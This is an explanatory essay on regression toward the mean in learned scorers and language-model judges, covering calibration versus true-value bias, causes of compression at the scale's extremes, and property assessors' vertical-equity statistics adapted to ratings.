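# Regression toward the mean in automated judges and its uneven harms

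## What does it mean for a scorer to regress toward the mean?

When a group is selected for being extreme on one variable, its average on a second variable will be closer to the average of the whole population, as Bland and Altman (1994) explain in *Some examples of regression towards the mean*. This effect, called regression toward the mean, is larger when the two variables are more weakly correlated. An automated score can be treated as the second variable. Language models grade essays, rate how hateful comments are and compare the answers of other AI systems, and each score estimates something the model has only partial evidence about. If these scores follow the usual rule, the most dangerous cases will on average look less dangerous than they are, and the best essays will look less good.

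The name comes from the Victorian statistician Francis Galton, who reported the effect in human height in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). He had the heights of 928 adult children and their parents, 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. Children were on average two-thirds as far from the population average as their mid-parent height was, in the same direction. For example, when the mid-parent height was three inches above average, the children were about two inches above average.

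Galton explained this by ancestry. A child inherits from its parents but also from remoter forebears, whose average height is simply that of the population, and he compared their influence to water poured into wine. But he also read his table in the other direction, starting from the children, and found that the parents of a tall man were on average only one-third as far from the mean as he was. Descendants cannot dilute their ancestors, so something else is going on. Galton saw what it was: people of middling height are so numerous that a very tall man is more often the somewhat exceptional son of ordinary parents than the ordinary son of exceptional ones. (The two fractions differ because averaging two people halves the variance, so mid-parents are less spread out to begin with.)

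Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls regression toward the mean a statistical phenomenon rather than a genetic one. He illustrates it by simulating two blood-pressure readings for each of 1,000 people, with no treatment in between. For the 285 people whose first reading is at least 95 mmHg, the average second reading is more than 2 mmHg lower. Their first readings were high partly because their usual pressure is high and partly by chance, and only their usual pressure carries over to the second reading.

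### Scorers, true values and two kinds of error

A scorer is any learned system that gives a case a number, such as a house-price model or a judge. A judge is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work or behaviour. (*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses "judge" only for models that grade other models' output and calls those that label human writing "raters", but the arithmetic is the same for both.) The score estimates a true value, such as what a house is worth, how good an essay is, or how much harm an action would do.

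Researchers usually don't observe the true value. They use a reference score instead, such as a sale price or a human rating, which has errors of its own. Even Galton's height data had this problem. He often did not know whether a family had measured with shoes on or off, and he estimated that the error in a single height exceeded two-thirds of an inch about half the time. Such errors matter because a noisy reference score can make a scorer appear to regress toward the mean when it does not.

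An offset is a constant error that makes a scorer harsh or lenient on every case alike. Compression means that scores vary less than the true values do, so that they are too high at the bottom and too low at the top. The compression slope measures it: the average rise in the score when the true value rises by one unit. With a population mean of μ, an offset of a and a slope of b, a case whose true value is y gets on average

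average score = μ + a + b(y − μ).

A perfect scorer has a = 0 and b = 1, and a slope below 1 means compression.

Offsets in real judges can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 below. A pure offset is easy to correct by shifting every score by the same amount. This doesn't fix compression, because raising the top scores, which are too low, also raises the bottom scores, which are already too high.

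### Two questions about the same score

A scorer is calibrated by score if, at every score, the cases given that score have a true value that averages to it. For example, all the cases that a judge scores 65 for danger should have an average true danger of 65. This is the ordinary meaning of calibration in medical prediction. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) says that the outcome should occur in X% of the patients whose predicted probability is X%.

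We can also group cases by their true value. A scorer is unbiased by true value if the average score in each group equals that group's true value. For example, the cases whose true danger is 80 would have an average score of 80.

The two requests sound alike, but they differ in the same way as Galton's two readings of his table. Weather forecasters have long kept them apart. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) describes both as ways of splitting up one joint record of forecasts and observations. One can look at what was observed given each forecast, or at what was forecast given each observation. In rainfall estimation, the two errors have names. *Improving Multisensor Precipitation Estimation via Adaptive Conditional Bias–Penalized Merging* (Jozaghi, Nabatian and colleagues, 2019) calls an error among cases with the same estimate a Type I conditional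 bias and links it to false alarms. It calls an error among cases with the same true rainfall a Type II conditional bias and links it to failures to detect an event. According to the paper, calibration can reduce Type I bias but not Type II, so it can't reduce the error that matters more to anyone worried about missed dangers.

### A danger score with an alarm at 70

An invented example shows how far apart the two answers can be. True danger is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, so a case at 80 is three standard deviations above the mean, and only about one case in 740 is that dangerous or worse. The scorer's evidence explains half the variance in danger, and the scorer returns the prediction with the smallest average squared error given that evidence. The simplest such evidence is one noisy reading of each case's danger, with normal errors whose standard deviation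 is also 10. Half the variance in readings is then noise, so the best prediction is halfway between 50 and the reading.

If a case's true danger is 80, its possible readings scatter evenly around 80. The scorer halves each reading's distance from 50, so the scores scatter around 50 + ½ × 30 = 65. The compression slope is one-half, which is also the share of variance that the evidence explains. In *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, Lee and Chen (2026) derive that, for least-squares prediction in general, the slope of the prediction on the truth equals R², the share of variance explained.

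Every case that scored 65 had a reading of 80. Some of these cases have a true danger of 80 and were read accurately, but cases with a true danger of 65 are about 29 times as common, and some of those were read 15 points too high. The true danger of all the cases that scored 65 averages exactly 65. So the scorer is perfectly calibrated by score, but it still scores cases with a true danger of 80 fifteen points too low on average.

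Skipping the halving and reporting the raw reading would replace one bias with another, as *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) shows for the general normal case. The raw reading is unbiased for a given true value, but for a given reading it overstates the distance from the mean. The best prediction is unbiased for a given reading, but for a given true value it understates that distance. In both cases the distance is off by a fraction equal to error variance divided by the sum of error variance and true variance, which is one-half here. Only a perfect score could be unbiased in both senses, which *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) proves for best estimates in general.

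An operator now sets an alarm at 70, the level of danger that calls for action. True danger exceeds 70 in 2.3% of cases. But the scores have a standard deviation of only 7.1, so just 0.23% of them exceed 70, and the alarm sounds a tenth as often as it should. For a case with a true danger of 80, the scores scatter around 65 with a standard deviation of 5, so the alarm sounds only 16% of the time.

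| | Best prediction | Raw reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of cases truly at 80 | 65 | 80 |
| Average truth of cases scored 65 | 65 | 57.5 |
| Average squared error | 50 | 100 |
| Share of all cases that trigger an alarm at 70 | 0.23% | 7.9% |
| Chance that a case at 80 triggers it | 16% | 84% |
| Share of cases truly above 70 that trigger it | 6% | 64% |
| Share of alarms where true danger is above 70 | 61% | 18% |

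The raw reading catches ten times as many of the dangerous cases, but more than four in five of its alarms are false. Which column is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which average squared error does not measure.

The problem lies more in how the operator uses the calibrated score than in the score itself. A score of 65 is the average true danger of cases that vary widely, and 24% of the cases with that score have a true danger above 70. The operator compares this average with a limit meant for individual cases.

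### Why rankings survive and thresholds do not

Uniform compression moves every score toward the mean by the same fraction, so it never changes the order of two cases. In the example, a reading of 80 becomes 65 and one of 70 becomes 60, so the first is still ahead. Someone who only wants the ten best essays, or the better of two answers, gets the same result. For the same reason, compression doesn't change the rank correlation between scores and true values.

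The harm comes when someone compares the score with a fixed number, such as a pass mark or an alarm level, or sets an amount in proportion to it, such as a payment or a safety budget. If the operator lowers the alarm level from 70 to about 64, the alarm sounds for 2.3% of cases, which is the correct rate, and catches about a third of the cases truly above 70 instead of 6%. It still misses the other two-thirds because the scorer has too little evidence to rank the cases correctly, and rescaling the scores doesn't correct their order.

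Compression can damage rankings when it isn't uniform. A scorer that has good evidence on some cases and poor evidence on others will pull scores in the second group more strongly toward the mean. A case with a true score of 80 but little evidence can then rank below a case with a true score of 70 and plenty of evidence.

A rank statistic can leave out a lot about how a judge scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares several automated judges with human raters on traits of writing such as grammar and cohesion. One of them, Jev Choice, has a rank correlation of 0.481 with the average of the human raters, while one human rater's correlation with another is 0.483. By that measure the judge is about as good as a person, though the comparison favors it somewhat because an average of raters is less noisy than a single rater. Yet its slope against the human scores is 0.37,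 and the slopes of all the judges range from 0.29 to 0.44. A judge as noisy as one human rater would have a slope above 0.50.

Sachdeva and Boudol found a similar split in hate-speech ratings. They built one severity scale from the ratings of nine language models and another from human ratings. The two scales ranked comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but at the severe end, a comment had to be much more severe before the models would endorse items about dehumanisation, violence or genocide. This distortion is at one end of the scale rather than a uniform compression, but a rank correlation still barely detects it.

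Offsets don't show up in correlations either. All twelve of Sunkavalli's judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays, meaning that the human scores would have passed them. Correcting the offset with 100 human-scored essays cut that to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

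### The same pattern in property tax

Researchers have measured this pattern in property assessment, where it affects people's tax bills. The property tax is the largest single source of revenue for American local governments (Berry, 2021, *Reassessing the Property Tax*), and it depends on an assessor's estimate of what each home is worth. The assessment ratio is the assessed value divided by the sale price. Equal ratios at every level of value give vertical equity. Ratios that fall as value rises are regressive, because owners of cheap homes then pay a higher effective rate. McMillen (2011), in *Assessment Regressivity*, notes that it is not uncommon for an assessor to value a $1 million home at $800,000 or $900,000, so under a 1% tax its owner pays an effective 0.8% or 0.9%. The tax is charged on the assessed value itself, so ranking the houses correctly does not help the owner of a cheap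 one. Berry finds that within a jurisdiction the cheapest tenth of homes have assessment ratios twice those of the most expensive tenth, and *Your House Is Worth More Than They Think* (2025) reports overvalued cheap homes and undervalued expensive ones in virtually every jurisdiction in the country. According to UChicago News' *Property tax burdens fall on nation's lowest-income homeowners, study finds*, Berry's earlier work estimated that roughly $2.2 billion in tax was wrongly shifted from high-value to low-value properties in Chicago alone. However, a sale price is only a noisy measure of what a home is worth, and assessors have argued for decades over which statistics can separate real regressivity from that noise.

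## Why would a learned scorer compress the extremes?

Even a model trained on an exact record of what every home was worth would tend to value expensive homes too low and cheap ones too high. The model has data on only part of what makes a home valuable, perhaps its floor area and location but not the state of its kitchen. This missing information makes compression unavoidable for any scorer that minimises average squared error. Training penalties, the limits of the scale and the way language models produce numbers can all add to the compression.

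### Missing information

Let Y be the true value and X the evidence about a case. The score with the smallest average squared error is S = E[Y | X], the average true value of all cases with that evidence. Write Y = S + e, where e is whatever the evidence leaves unexplained. Among cases with the same evidence e averages to zero, so it is uncorrelated with S. Therefore

Var(Y) = Var(S) + Var(e), and Cov(S, Y) = Var(S).

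R², the share of variance that the evidence explains, is Var(S)/Var(Y), so the variance of the scores is R² times the variance of the true values. The compression slope is the slope of S on Y:

Cov(S, Y)/Var(Y) = Var(S)/Var(Y) = R².

For linear regression, Lee and Chen write the average error at a true value y as (R² − 1)(y − μ). If R² is 0.9, a case three standard deviations above the mean scores 0.3 standard deviations too low on average. If R² is 0.25, it scores 2.25 standard deviations too low on average.

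This also happens with more flexible models. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues prove an equivalent result in *Fair Property Tax* (2026) for the best squared-error predictor of any form: the covariance between its error and the truth is minus the average variance that the evidence leaves unexplained. When the relationship between the predictions and the truth is curved, R² is still the slope of the best straight line, but the bias at a particular true value can be larger or smaller than the line implies.

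Comparing the spread of the scores with the spread of the true values understates the compression, because the standard deviation of the scores is the true standard deviation multiplied by the square root of R², not by R² itself. In the danger-score example, the scores had 71% of the true spread, but the slope was one-half.

*A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (Lee and Chen, 2024) starts with a score that is unbiased at each true value, meaning that items with the same true value receive that value on average, and gives an inequality for when shrinking such scores toward the mean reduces the average squared error. Suppose the variance of the score's errors is half the variance of the true values. Moving every score toward the mean by any fraction below two-thirds then reduces the average squared error. The best fraction is one-third, which cuts the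 error by a third. A training procedure that minimises squared error will find this improvement.

If missing information is the only cause, the scores should still be calibrated by score, because the slope of Y on S is Cov(S, Y)/Var(S) = 1. Compression should also be worse for groups of cases where the scorer has less evidence. Once the model has learned E[Y | X], only better evidence about each case will reduce the compression, not more training examples of the same kind.

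### Why an imperfect score can't be unbiased both ways

The proof that only a perfect score can be both calibrated by score and unbiased by true value takes a few lines. Calibration by score means that E[Y | S] = S. Multiplying both sides by S and averaging over all cases gives

E[SY] = E[S²].

Being unbiased by true value means that E[S | Y] = Y. Multiplying by Y and averaging gives

E[SY] = E[Y²].

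If both conditions hold, then

E[(S − Y)²] = E[S²] − 2E[SY] + E[Y²] = 0.

An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so the score equals the true value in every case (strictly, with probability one).

The proof needs only finite variances, not normal distributions, a linear model or a training procedure, so it applies to human experts as much as to machines. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, call the result well known and add a formula for the size of the conflict. When an unbiased estimate of the true value exists, the average squared error of the best estimate equals the average product of its bias and the true value, where the bias is the true value minus the average score at that value. In the danger-score example, the bias at y is (y − 50)/2 and the formula gives 50, which matches the average squared error of the best prediction.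 So a calibrated score can have a small bias at the extremes only if it is very accurate.

### Penalties and scarce extreme examples

Real models learn from a limited number of cases, and developers usually add a regularisation penalty, which discourages a close fit to the training data. Suppose a linear model has one standardised predictor and n training cases, and the penalty adds λ times the squared coefficient to the sum of squared errors. The fitted coefficient is then n/(n + λ) times the least-squares coefficient. With n = 100 and λ = 25, this factor is 0.8, so if R² is 0.5, the compression slope falls from 0.5 to about 0.4. With 10,000 cases, the same penalty barely changes the slope.

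Unlike missing information, this extra shrinkage makes the average true value rise by more than one point for each point of score. In the example, it now rises by 1.25 points, so cases with high scores have true values that are, on average, even higher. A moderate penalty can still be worth having, because a model fitted to a small sample without one often fits noise and spreads its scores too widely on new cases.

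A shortage of extreme training examples has a similar effect. A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar training cases. If few of those cases are extreme, the forest averages them with milder ones, and it can never return a value above the highest outcome in its training data. This compression should be worst in the tails, and it should ease as developers add extreme examples, even if the evidence about each case gets no better.

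The amount of compression can depend on the method. In a 2024 simulation, Lee and Chen trained four standard methods on 100 cases with ten predictors and a linear relationship, then tested them on 100 new cases. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the compression slope on the new cases was 0.61 for kernel ridge regression, 0.44 for the lasso, 0.32 for XGBoost and 0.25 for a random forest. All four had the same predictors, so missing information can't explain the differences. XGBoost had a slope of 0.98 on its own training data, so a developer who checked only that data would have found almost no compression. The ranking of methods isn't stable, since XGBoost compressed the least of the four in two further simulations with curved relationships.

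A more accurate model can also be more compressed. Acevedo Villena and colleagues compared two models on 38,290 home sales in Cook County, Illinois, that were held out from training. LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, explained 89% of the variance in prices, and a linear regression explained 80%. But the ratio of estimated value to sale price fell by about 9% with each doubling of a home's value under LightGBM, and by less than 2% under the linear model. This is consistent with the R² result, which describes the best possible predictor for given evidence. A worse model can have a slope closer to 1 because its scores are too spread out. The two models also processed the predictors differently, so the gap isn't due only to model type.

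### The ends of the scale

Suppose a judge scores cases from 0 to 5, gives the right score 60% of the time, and otherwise misses by one point, equally often in each direction. Cases truly at 3 average 3. The judge can't score above 5, so if it gives a 5 whenever it would have missed upward, cases truly at 5 average 4.8. Likewise, cases truly at 0 average 0.2. Averaging repeated scores, a common way to steady a judge, doesn't help, because ten scores average to 5 only if all ten are 5.

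On a bounded scale, we should therefore expect compression near the ends and none in the middle, and more compression when the judge is noisier. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found errors in roughly these places. They had GPT-5 and several other models score drawings of a clock, a screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Their 597 test drawings included about 100 at each level. Of the 97 drawings that human scorers rated 0, GPT-5 rated 57 as 1. Of the 100 that they rated 5, it rated 60 as 4. Its errors at levels 2 and 3 were smaller and more balanced.

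The six-level scale can't fully explain the compression. An image model trained on scored clock drawings used the same scale, but only 25.6% of its scores erred toward the centre, compared with 34.0% of GPT-5's.

At the bottom of the scale, GPT-5 seems to have applied too strict a standard for giving a 0. Its zeros were nearly always right, with only two going to drawings that belonged at 1, but it gave a 0 to only 35% of the drawings that deserved one. The top is harder to interpret. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that belonged at 4 and to only 22 that belonged at 5, so it wasn't telling the two apart, which looks more like missing information than a scoring tendency. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a scoring tendency rather than a limit of perception, since the model evidently can give a 5. When the researchers put 30 scored drawings in the prompt, accuracy on the true 5s rose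 from 22% to 52%, while accuracy on the true 0s rose only from 35% to 41%.

### Number habits

Language models also produce some numbers more often than others, whatever they are scoring. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether this bias comes from alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. They compared four open models (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) before and after alignment. The models rated machine translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words from 0 to 9, and each final score was the average of ten attempts.

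After alignment training, the translation scores for several language pairs piled up around 8, even though the human scores were distributed quite differently. The researchers measured the pile-up with kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and rises when most scores sit at one value with a few far away. For English-to-German translations, the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5. Alignment training raised the kurtosis of Gemma's scores from 0.3 to 128, Mistral's from 0.4 to 53, and Llama's from 2.5 to 21.

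Their full results are more mixed than these figures suggest. For grammar corrections, kurtosis rose in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. For translations, it rose in only 15 of 28 combinations of model and language pair, including all seven for Gemma but just one for Qwen. Alignment training also improved the correlation with human scores in 24 of those 28, so the aligned models were usually better judges despite their tendency to avoid extreme scores. The unaligned models may have seemed to lack this tendency only because they followed the instructions poorly and gave nearly random scores, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge. All four models are also small and far weaker than the best judges now available.

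Halving every score's distance from the mean leaves kurtosis unchanged, so kurtosis doesn't measure compression either. The pile-up does show that scores can be drawn toward a number the judge gives often, rather than toward the population average. If that number is 8 out of 9, the worst translations score far too high and the best only slightly too low. A danger judge with scores drawn toward 8 would likewise exaggerate mild cases, while one with scores drawn toward 2 would understate severe ones.

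Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, isolated models' preferences for certain numbers by giving them nothing to judge. They asked five open models for random numbers within a scoring range and recorded how far the answers were from uniform. The preferred numbers depended on the model, the task and the range. Adjusting the models' scores for these preferences cut the average squared error on summary ratings from 2.15 to 1.02, which suggests that the preferences were distorting the scores. On ratings of how helpful an answer was, the error fell only from 1.75 to 1.69.

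Human raters are known to avoid the ends of a scale, and Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that models learn this habit from training on human preferences, but they didn't test the hypothesis. Sato and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the question either, because it treats alignment training as a single step, and the developers have not disclosed all the data and methods they used. Comparing a model before and after preference training alone would be a more direct test.

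The judges' favourite scores in these experiments fit better with a reluctance to give the top score than with a pull toward the middle. Sato and colleagues' models favoured 8 out of 9, and GPT-5 gave 4s to clock drawings that deserved 5s. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports a judge that preferred a score of 4 on benchmarks with five-point scales. Changing the rubric's order or the score labels affected the judges in that study somewhat, but didn't fundamentally change the distribution of scores for most of them.

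### Why a prompted judge may not compress at all

The R² result applies to a scorer that someone has trained to minimise squared error against the true value. A prompted judge has usually had no such training. It receives a rubric and a piece of work and returns a number, and nothing in the mathematics fixes how widely its numbers spread. For any scorer,

compression slope = r × (standard deviation of scores ÷ standard deviation of true values),

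where r is the correlation between scores and true values. The judge's evidence, and how well it uses it, limit r. The spread depends on how the judge uses the scale. An offset changes neither, so a judge can be harsh or lenient with any slope. With r = 0.5, the possibilities include:

| Spread of scores relative to true values | Compression slope | Rise in true value per point of score |
|---|---|---|
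| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.17 |

A judge in the first row spreads its scores as much as a least-squares predictor, whose scores are compressed but calibrated. A judge in the last row spreads its scores too widely, scoring high cases too high and low cases too low.

I still expect compression more often than not, because of the second row. If a judge's scores spread as widely as the true values, its slope equals the correlation r, which is below 1 unless the judge is perfect. An imperfect judge can reach a slope of 1 only if its scores spread more widely than the true values. Sunkavalli's essay judges have correlations of about 0.5 with the human scores, so their scores would have to spread about twice as widely as the human ones to reach a slope of 1.

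But compression is only a default, and the outcome for a particular judge has to be measured. Sunkavalli also had eleven of the models score four sets of English essays, each with two independent human ratings, and used one rating to group the essays and the other to check the judges. All eleven compressed the scale on two of the sets. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, which consisted of long narrative essays, the typical judge stretched the scale. The same models scored all four sets, so whether they compressed depended on the essays, the rubric or the scale, not just the model.

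## How do property assessors measure the problem?

Property assessors check their valuations with a sales ratio study. They divide the assessed value of each recently sold home by its sale price and look at how these assessment ratios vary. The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), a professional body for government assessors, publishes the procedure and the acceptable results in its *Standard on Ratio Studies*, whose current version is from 2013. The standard is voluntary, but governments can adopt it into their own rules, as Indiana did in the Indiana Administrative Code's *"IAAO Standard on Ratio Studies" defined*.

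Before calculating any ratios, the assessor removes sales that don't reflect the market, adjusts prices for market changes since the sale, and checks that the sold homes are representative of the unsold ones. Some assessors undermine the study by "sales chasing", which means revaluing only the homes that have just sold. Their ratios then look excellent but don't show how accurately the unsold homes are valued. IAAO's draft revised *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) therefore treats unusually uniform ratios as a warning sign. A developer can make the same mistake by tuning an automated judge's prompt on the human-rated cases that will later be used to test the judge.

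Suppose three homes sold for $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000, and an assessor values them at $120,000, $200,000 and $340,000. The assessment ratios are 1.20, 1.00 and 0.85. A ratio study starts with the overall level, where the median ratio is 1.00 and the mean is 1.02. The weighted mean, which is total assessed value divided by total sale price, is 0.94. All three measures fall within the adopted range of 0.90 to 1.10, so the assessor passes.

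### The spread of the ratios

The coefficient of dispersion (COD) is the average distance of the ratios from their median, as a percentage of the median. If rᵢ is the ratio for home i and m is the median ratio,

COD = 100 × average of |rᵢ − m| ÷ m.

The distances for the three homes are 0.20, 0 and 0.15, so the COD is 11.7. This is within the adopted range of 5 to 15 for older or more varied single-family areas, so the assessor passes again. The same result would fail in newer or more uniform areas, where the upper limit is 10.

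The COD doesn't depend on which homes have the high ratios. If the assessor had valued the cheapest home at $85,000 and the most expensive at $480,000, the ratios would be 0.85, 1.00 and 1.20. The COD would still be 11.7, but now the owner of the most expensive home would pay too much. So the COD can't detect regressivity, and assessors need other statistics that compare the ratios with the homes' values.

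### Comparing the ratios with value

The oldest and simplest of these in common use is the price-related differential (PRD):

PRD = mean ratio ÷ weighted mean ratio.

Expensive homes count for more in the weighted mean. If their ratios are low, the weighted mean is below the ordinary mean and the PRD is above 1. More exactly, the weighted mean equals the mean ratio plus the covariance of ratio and price divided by the average price, so the PRD is 1 only when ratios and prices are uncorrelated. For the three homes it is 1.017 ÷ 0.943 = 1.08. The adopted range is 0.98 to 1.03, so the assessor fails. (The definition is easy to invert. McMillen's article and a table in the 2026 draft both do so once, although their figures use the right version.)

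Rakow and Bidanset warn in *Assessment Tools and Techniques to Measure and Diagnose Issues with Vertical Equity* that a few high-priced properties can make the PRD indicate regressivity where there is none. Jensen (2009) shows in *The effects of heterogeneous variance on the detection of regressivity and progressivity* that uneven variation in sale prices can also distort the PRD, which can rise substantially if prices vary more among expensive properties and fall if they vary less. Greater variation among expensive properties is common, because a typical 10% variation in price is many more dollars on an expensive property.

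The PRD can also miss real regressivity. In DuPage County, Illinois, McMillen found that assessment ratios fell with price for all homes above about $100,000. Yet the county's PRD and COD were within their limits of 1.03 and 15.

The coefficient of price-related bias (PRB) measures how much the ratio changes when a home's value doubles. The assessor first estimates each home's value as the average of its sale price P and its assessed value A, after dividing A by the median ratio to remove any overall error in level:

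V = ½ (P + A ÷ m).

The PRB is then the slope of a straight line fitted to

(r − m) ÷ m against log₂(V ÷ median V).

Assessors average sale prices with assessed values because an error in a sale price changes both the ratio and the home's apparent value, which makes assessments look more regressive than they are. Using assessed values alone would bias the result in the other direction.

The three homes have estimated values of $110,000, $200,000 and $370,000. The PRB is −0.20, which means the ratio falls by about 20% of the median each time value doubles. The adopted range is −0.05 to 0.05, so the assessor fails by a wide margin.

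A high-priced outlier affects the PRB less than the PRD, but the PRB assumes that the ratio changes by the same amount with every doubling in value. Acevedo Villena and colleagues found that the ratio for LightGBM in Cook County fell 9% per doubling, a PRB of −0.091. The median ratio was 1.15 in the cheapest tenth of homes and between 0.91 and 0.96 in each of the other nine tenths. The model therefore overvalued the cheapest homes relative to all the others, a pattern that a straight line describes poorly. Rakow and Bidanset also cite research by McMillen and Singh, which found that regression-based measures like the PRB can show regressivity where there is none.

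Researchers often use a simpler slope, from a regression of the log of the ratio on the log of the sale price:

log slope = Cov(log r, log P) ÷ Var(log P).

Because log r = log A − log P, the log slope equals the slope of log A on log P, minus 1. A log slope of zero means assessed values are proportional to prices. For the three homes it is −0.25, so when the price rises by 1%, the assessed value rises by only about 0.75%. When the price doubles, the ratio falls by about 16%. The PRB is a little larger because averaging prices with compressed assessments brings the homes' estimated values closer together.

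The IAAO has no accepted range for the log slope. Acevedo Villena and colleagues use it to design a training penalty, but they caution that it isn't a complete measure of vertical equity. The slope uses only the sale price to measure value, so it has the bias that the PRB's averaging is meant to reduce. It can also be zero when the ratios are high at both ends of the market and low in the middle.

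### The modified Kakwani index

The modified Kakwani index (MKI) comes from research on income inequality. It starts from the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every home has the same price and approaches 1 if a few homes hold nearly all the value. With F as a home's rank by sale price, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, the Gini coefficient of prices is

2 Cov(P, F) ÷ average P.

Replacing P with assessed value A, but still ranking homes by sale price, gives the concentration index of the assessments:

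2 Cov(A, F) ÷ average A.

The MKI is the concentration index divided by the Gini coefficient. It equals 1 if assessed value is distributed across the price ranking in the same way as sale price. If it is below 1, expensive homes have a smaller share of assessed value than of sale value, which is regressive.

The MKI is closely related to the compression slope. If assessed values follow a straight line in price with slope b, then Cov(A, F) is b times Cov(P, F), so the MKI is b times the average price divided by the average assessed value. When the overall level of assessments is right, the two averages are equal and the MKI equals b, the compression slope.

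According to IAAO's draft, some people consider an MKI between 0.95 and 1.05 optimal for groups of similar properties, and between 0.90 and 1.10 for small or varied groups. IAAO has not adopted either range. The draft also notes that the index is harder to calculate and explain than the other measures. Because it ranks homes by sale price, it tends to show too much regressivity when errors in the prices are large enough to reorder many homes.

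### The Vertical Equity Indicator

The 2026 draft would make a new statistic, the Vertical Equity Indicator (VEI), the main test. The assessor sorts homes by the same averaged value that the PRB uses and divides them into equal groups: halves for 20 to 50 sales, quarters for 51 to 500, and tenths for more than 500. (The draft's printed formula for the averaged value omits one of the two halves, but the text makes clear that price and assessment have equal weight.) Then

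VEI = 100 × (median ratio of the highest group − median ratio of the lowest group) ÷ overall median ratio.

A negative VEI means that assessments are regressive. The draft proposes a range of −10% to 10%. Treating each of the three homes as its own group gives a VEI of −35%, although the draft requires at least 20 sales for a real test.

If the VEI is outside the range, the assessor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the median ratio in each of the two end groups. If the intervals overlap, the result is acceptable. Otherwise, the assessments fail only if the gap between the nearest ends of the intervals is more than 10% of the overall median.

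The draft works through a sample of 54 home sales. The median ratio is 0.73 in the lowest quarter and 1.15 in the highest, which gives a VEI of 49%. The confidence intervals run from 0.64 to 0.85 and from 1.00 to 1.25, so the gap between them is 0.15, or 18% of the overall median. The assessments fail because they are progressive, meaning that expensive homes have higher ratios. The PRB, at 0.19, also shows this pattern. But the PRD is 0.993, well inside its range, so an assessor who used only the PRD would have found no problem.

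The confidence intervals protect assessors from failing by chance, but they also mean that some serious inequities in small samples are missed. With intervals as wide as those in the example, the two medians would have to be about 41% apart before the assessments failed. The VEI compares only the end groups, so the draft also recommends plotting all the groups.

### Which ranges are official?

IAAO published the first draft of its new standard in August 2025, with the VEI as the main test of vertical equity. IAAO (2026) reports in a summary of later changes that members objected because the draft discussed no other measure. The second draft, released in May 2026, therefore compares the VEI with the PRB, PRD and MKI, but keeps it as the primary measure for compliance. The 2013 version remains the recommended guidance until the board approves a final text (IAAO, *New draft Ratio Studies standard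 exposed*, 2026).

According to IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026), the committee was working toward a third draft in July 2026. The VEI range was therefore still a proposal when the board agreed that the VEI is the preferred method but that assessors can use the others.

| Statistic | Range | Status of the range | Three homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COD | 5 to 15 | Adopted, for older or varied areas | 11.7 |
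| PRD | 0.98 to 1.03 | Adopted | 1.08 |
| PRB | −0.05 to 0.05 | Adopted | −0.20 |
| Log slope | None | None | −0.25 |
| MKI | 0.95 to 1.05 | Mentioned in the 2026 draft | Not calculated |
| VEI | −10% to 10% | Proposed in the 2026 draft | −35%, for illustration |

An assessor can meet even the adopted ranges without being neutral. Rakow and Bidanset give the example of Boston, which revalues homes every year and is well within IAAO's standards for vertical equity. Its PRD, PRB and ratios by tenth of the market are still all slightly regressive. They also quote an IAAO task force that declined to recommend any single test and asked assessors to report several. That seems better advice than relying on the VEI alone, because these statistics often disagree.

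### From sale prices to ratings

A ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. A price has one, but a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't, because we could relabel the scale as 0 to 9 without changing anyone's judgement. If a judge gives an essay 3 and human raters give it 2, the ratio is 1.5. On the relabelled scale the same ratings are 2 and 1, and the ratio is 2.

On such a scale, a constant offset can also look like compression when measured by ratios. Suppose a judge gives 3, 6 and 9 to three essays whose true scores are 2, 5 and 8. The judge is one point too lenient on every essay and doesn't compress the scale. But the ratios fall from 1.50 to 1.13, and the PRD is 1.06, which would count as regressive. If the judge were one point too harsh instead, the PRD would be 0.91, which would count as progressive.

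For ratings, it is better to use the signed error, which is the judge's score minus the reference score. Most of the assessors' statistics then have a counterpart:

| For property | For ratings |
|---|---|
| Median ratio | Average signed error |
| COD | Average distance of the signed errors from their median |
| PRB, log slope or MKI | Compression slope |
| VEI | Average signed error in the lowest group and in the highest group |

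The PRD has no separate counterpart because the compression slope already covers what it measures. If a judge's score has a true zero, such as an estimate of money lost in a cyberattack, the original statistics can apply directly.

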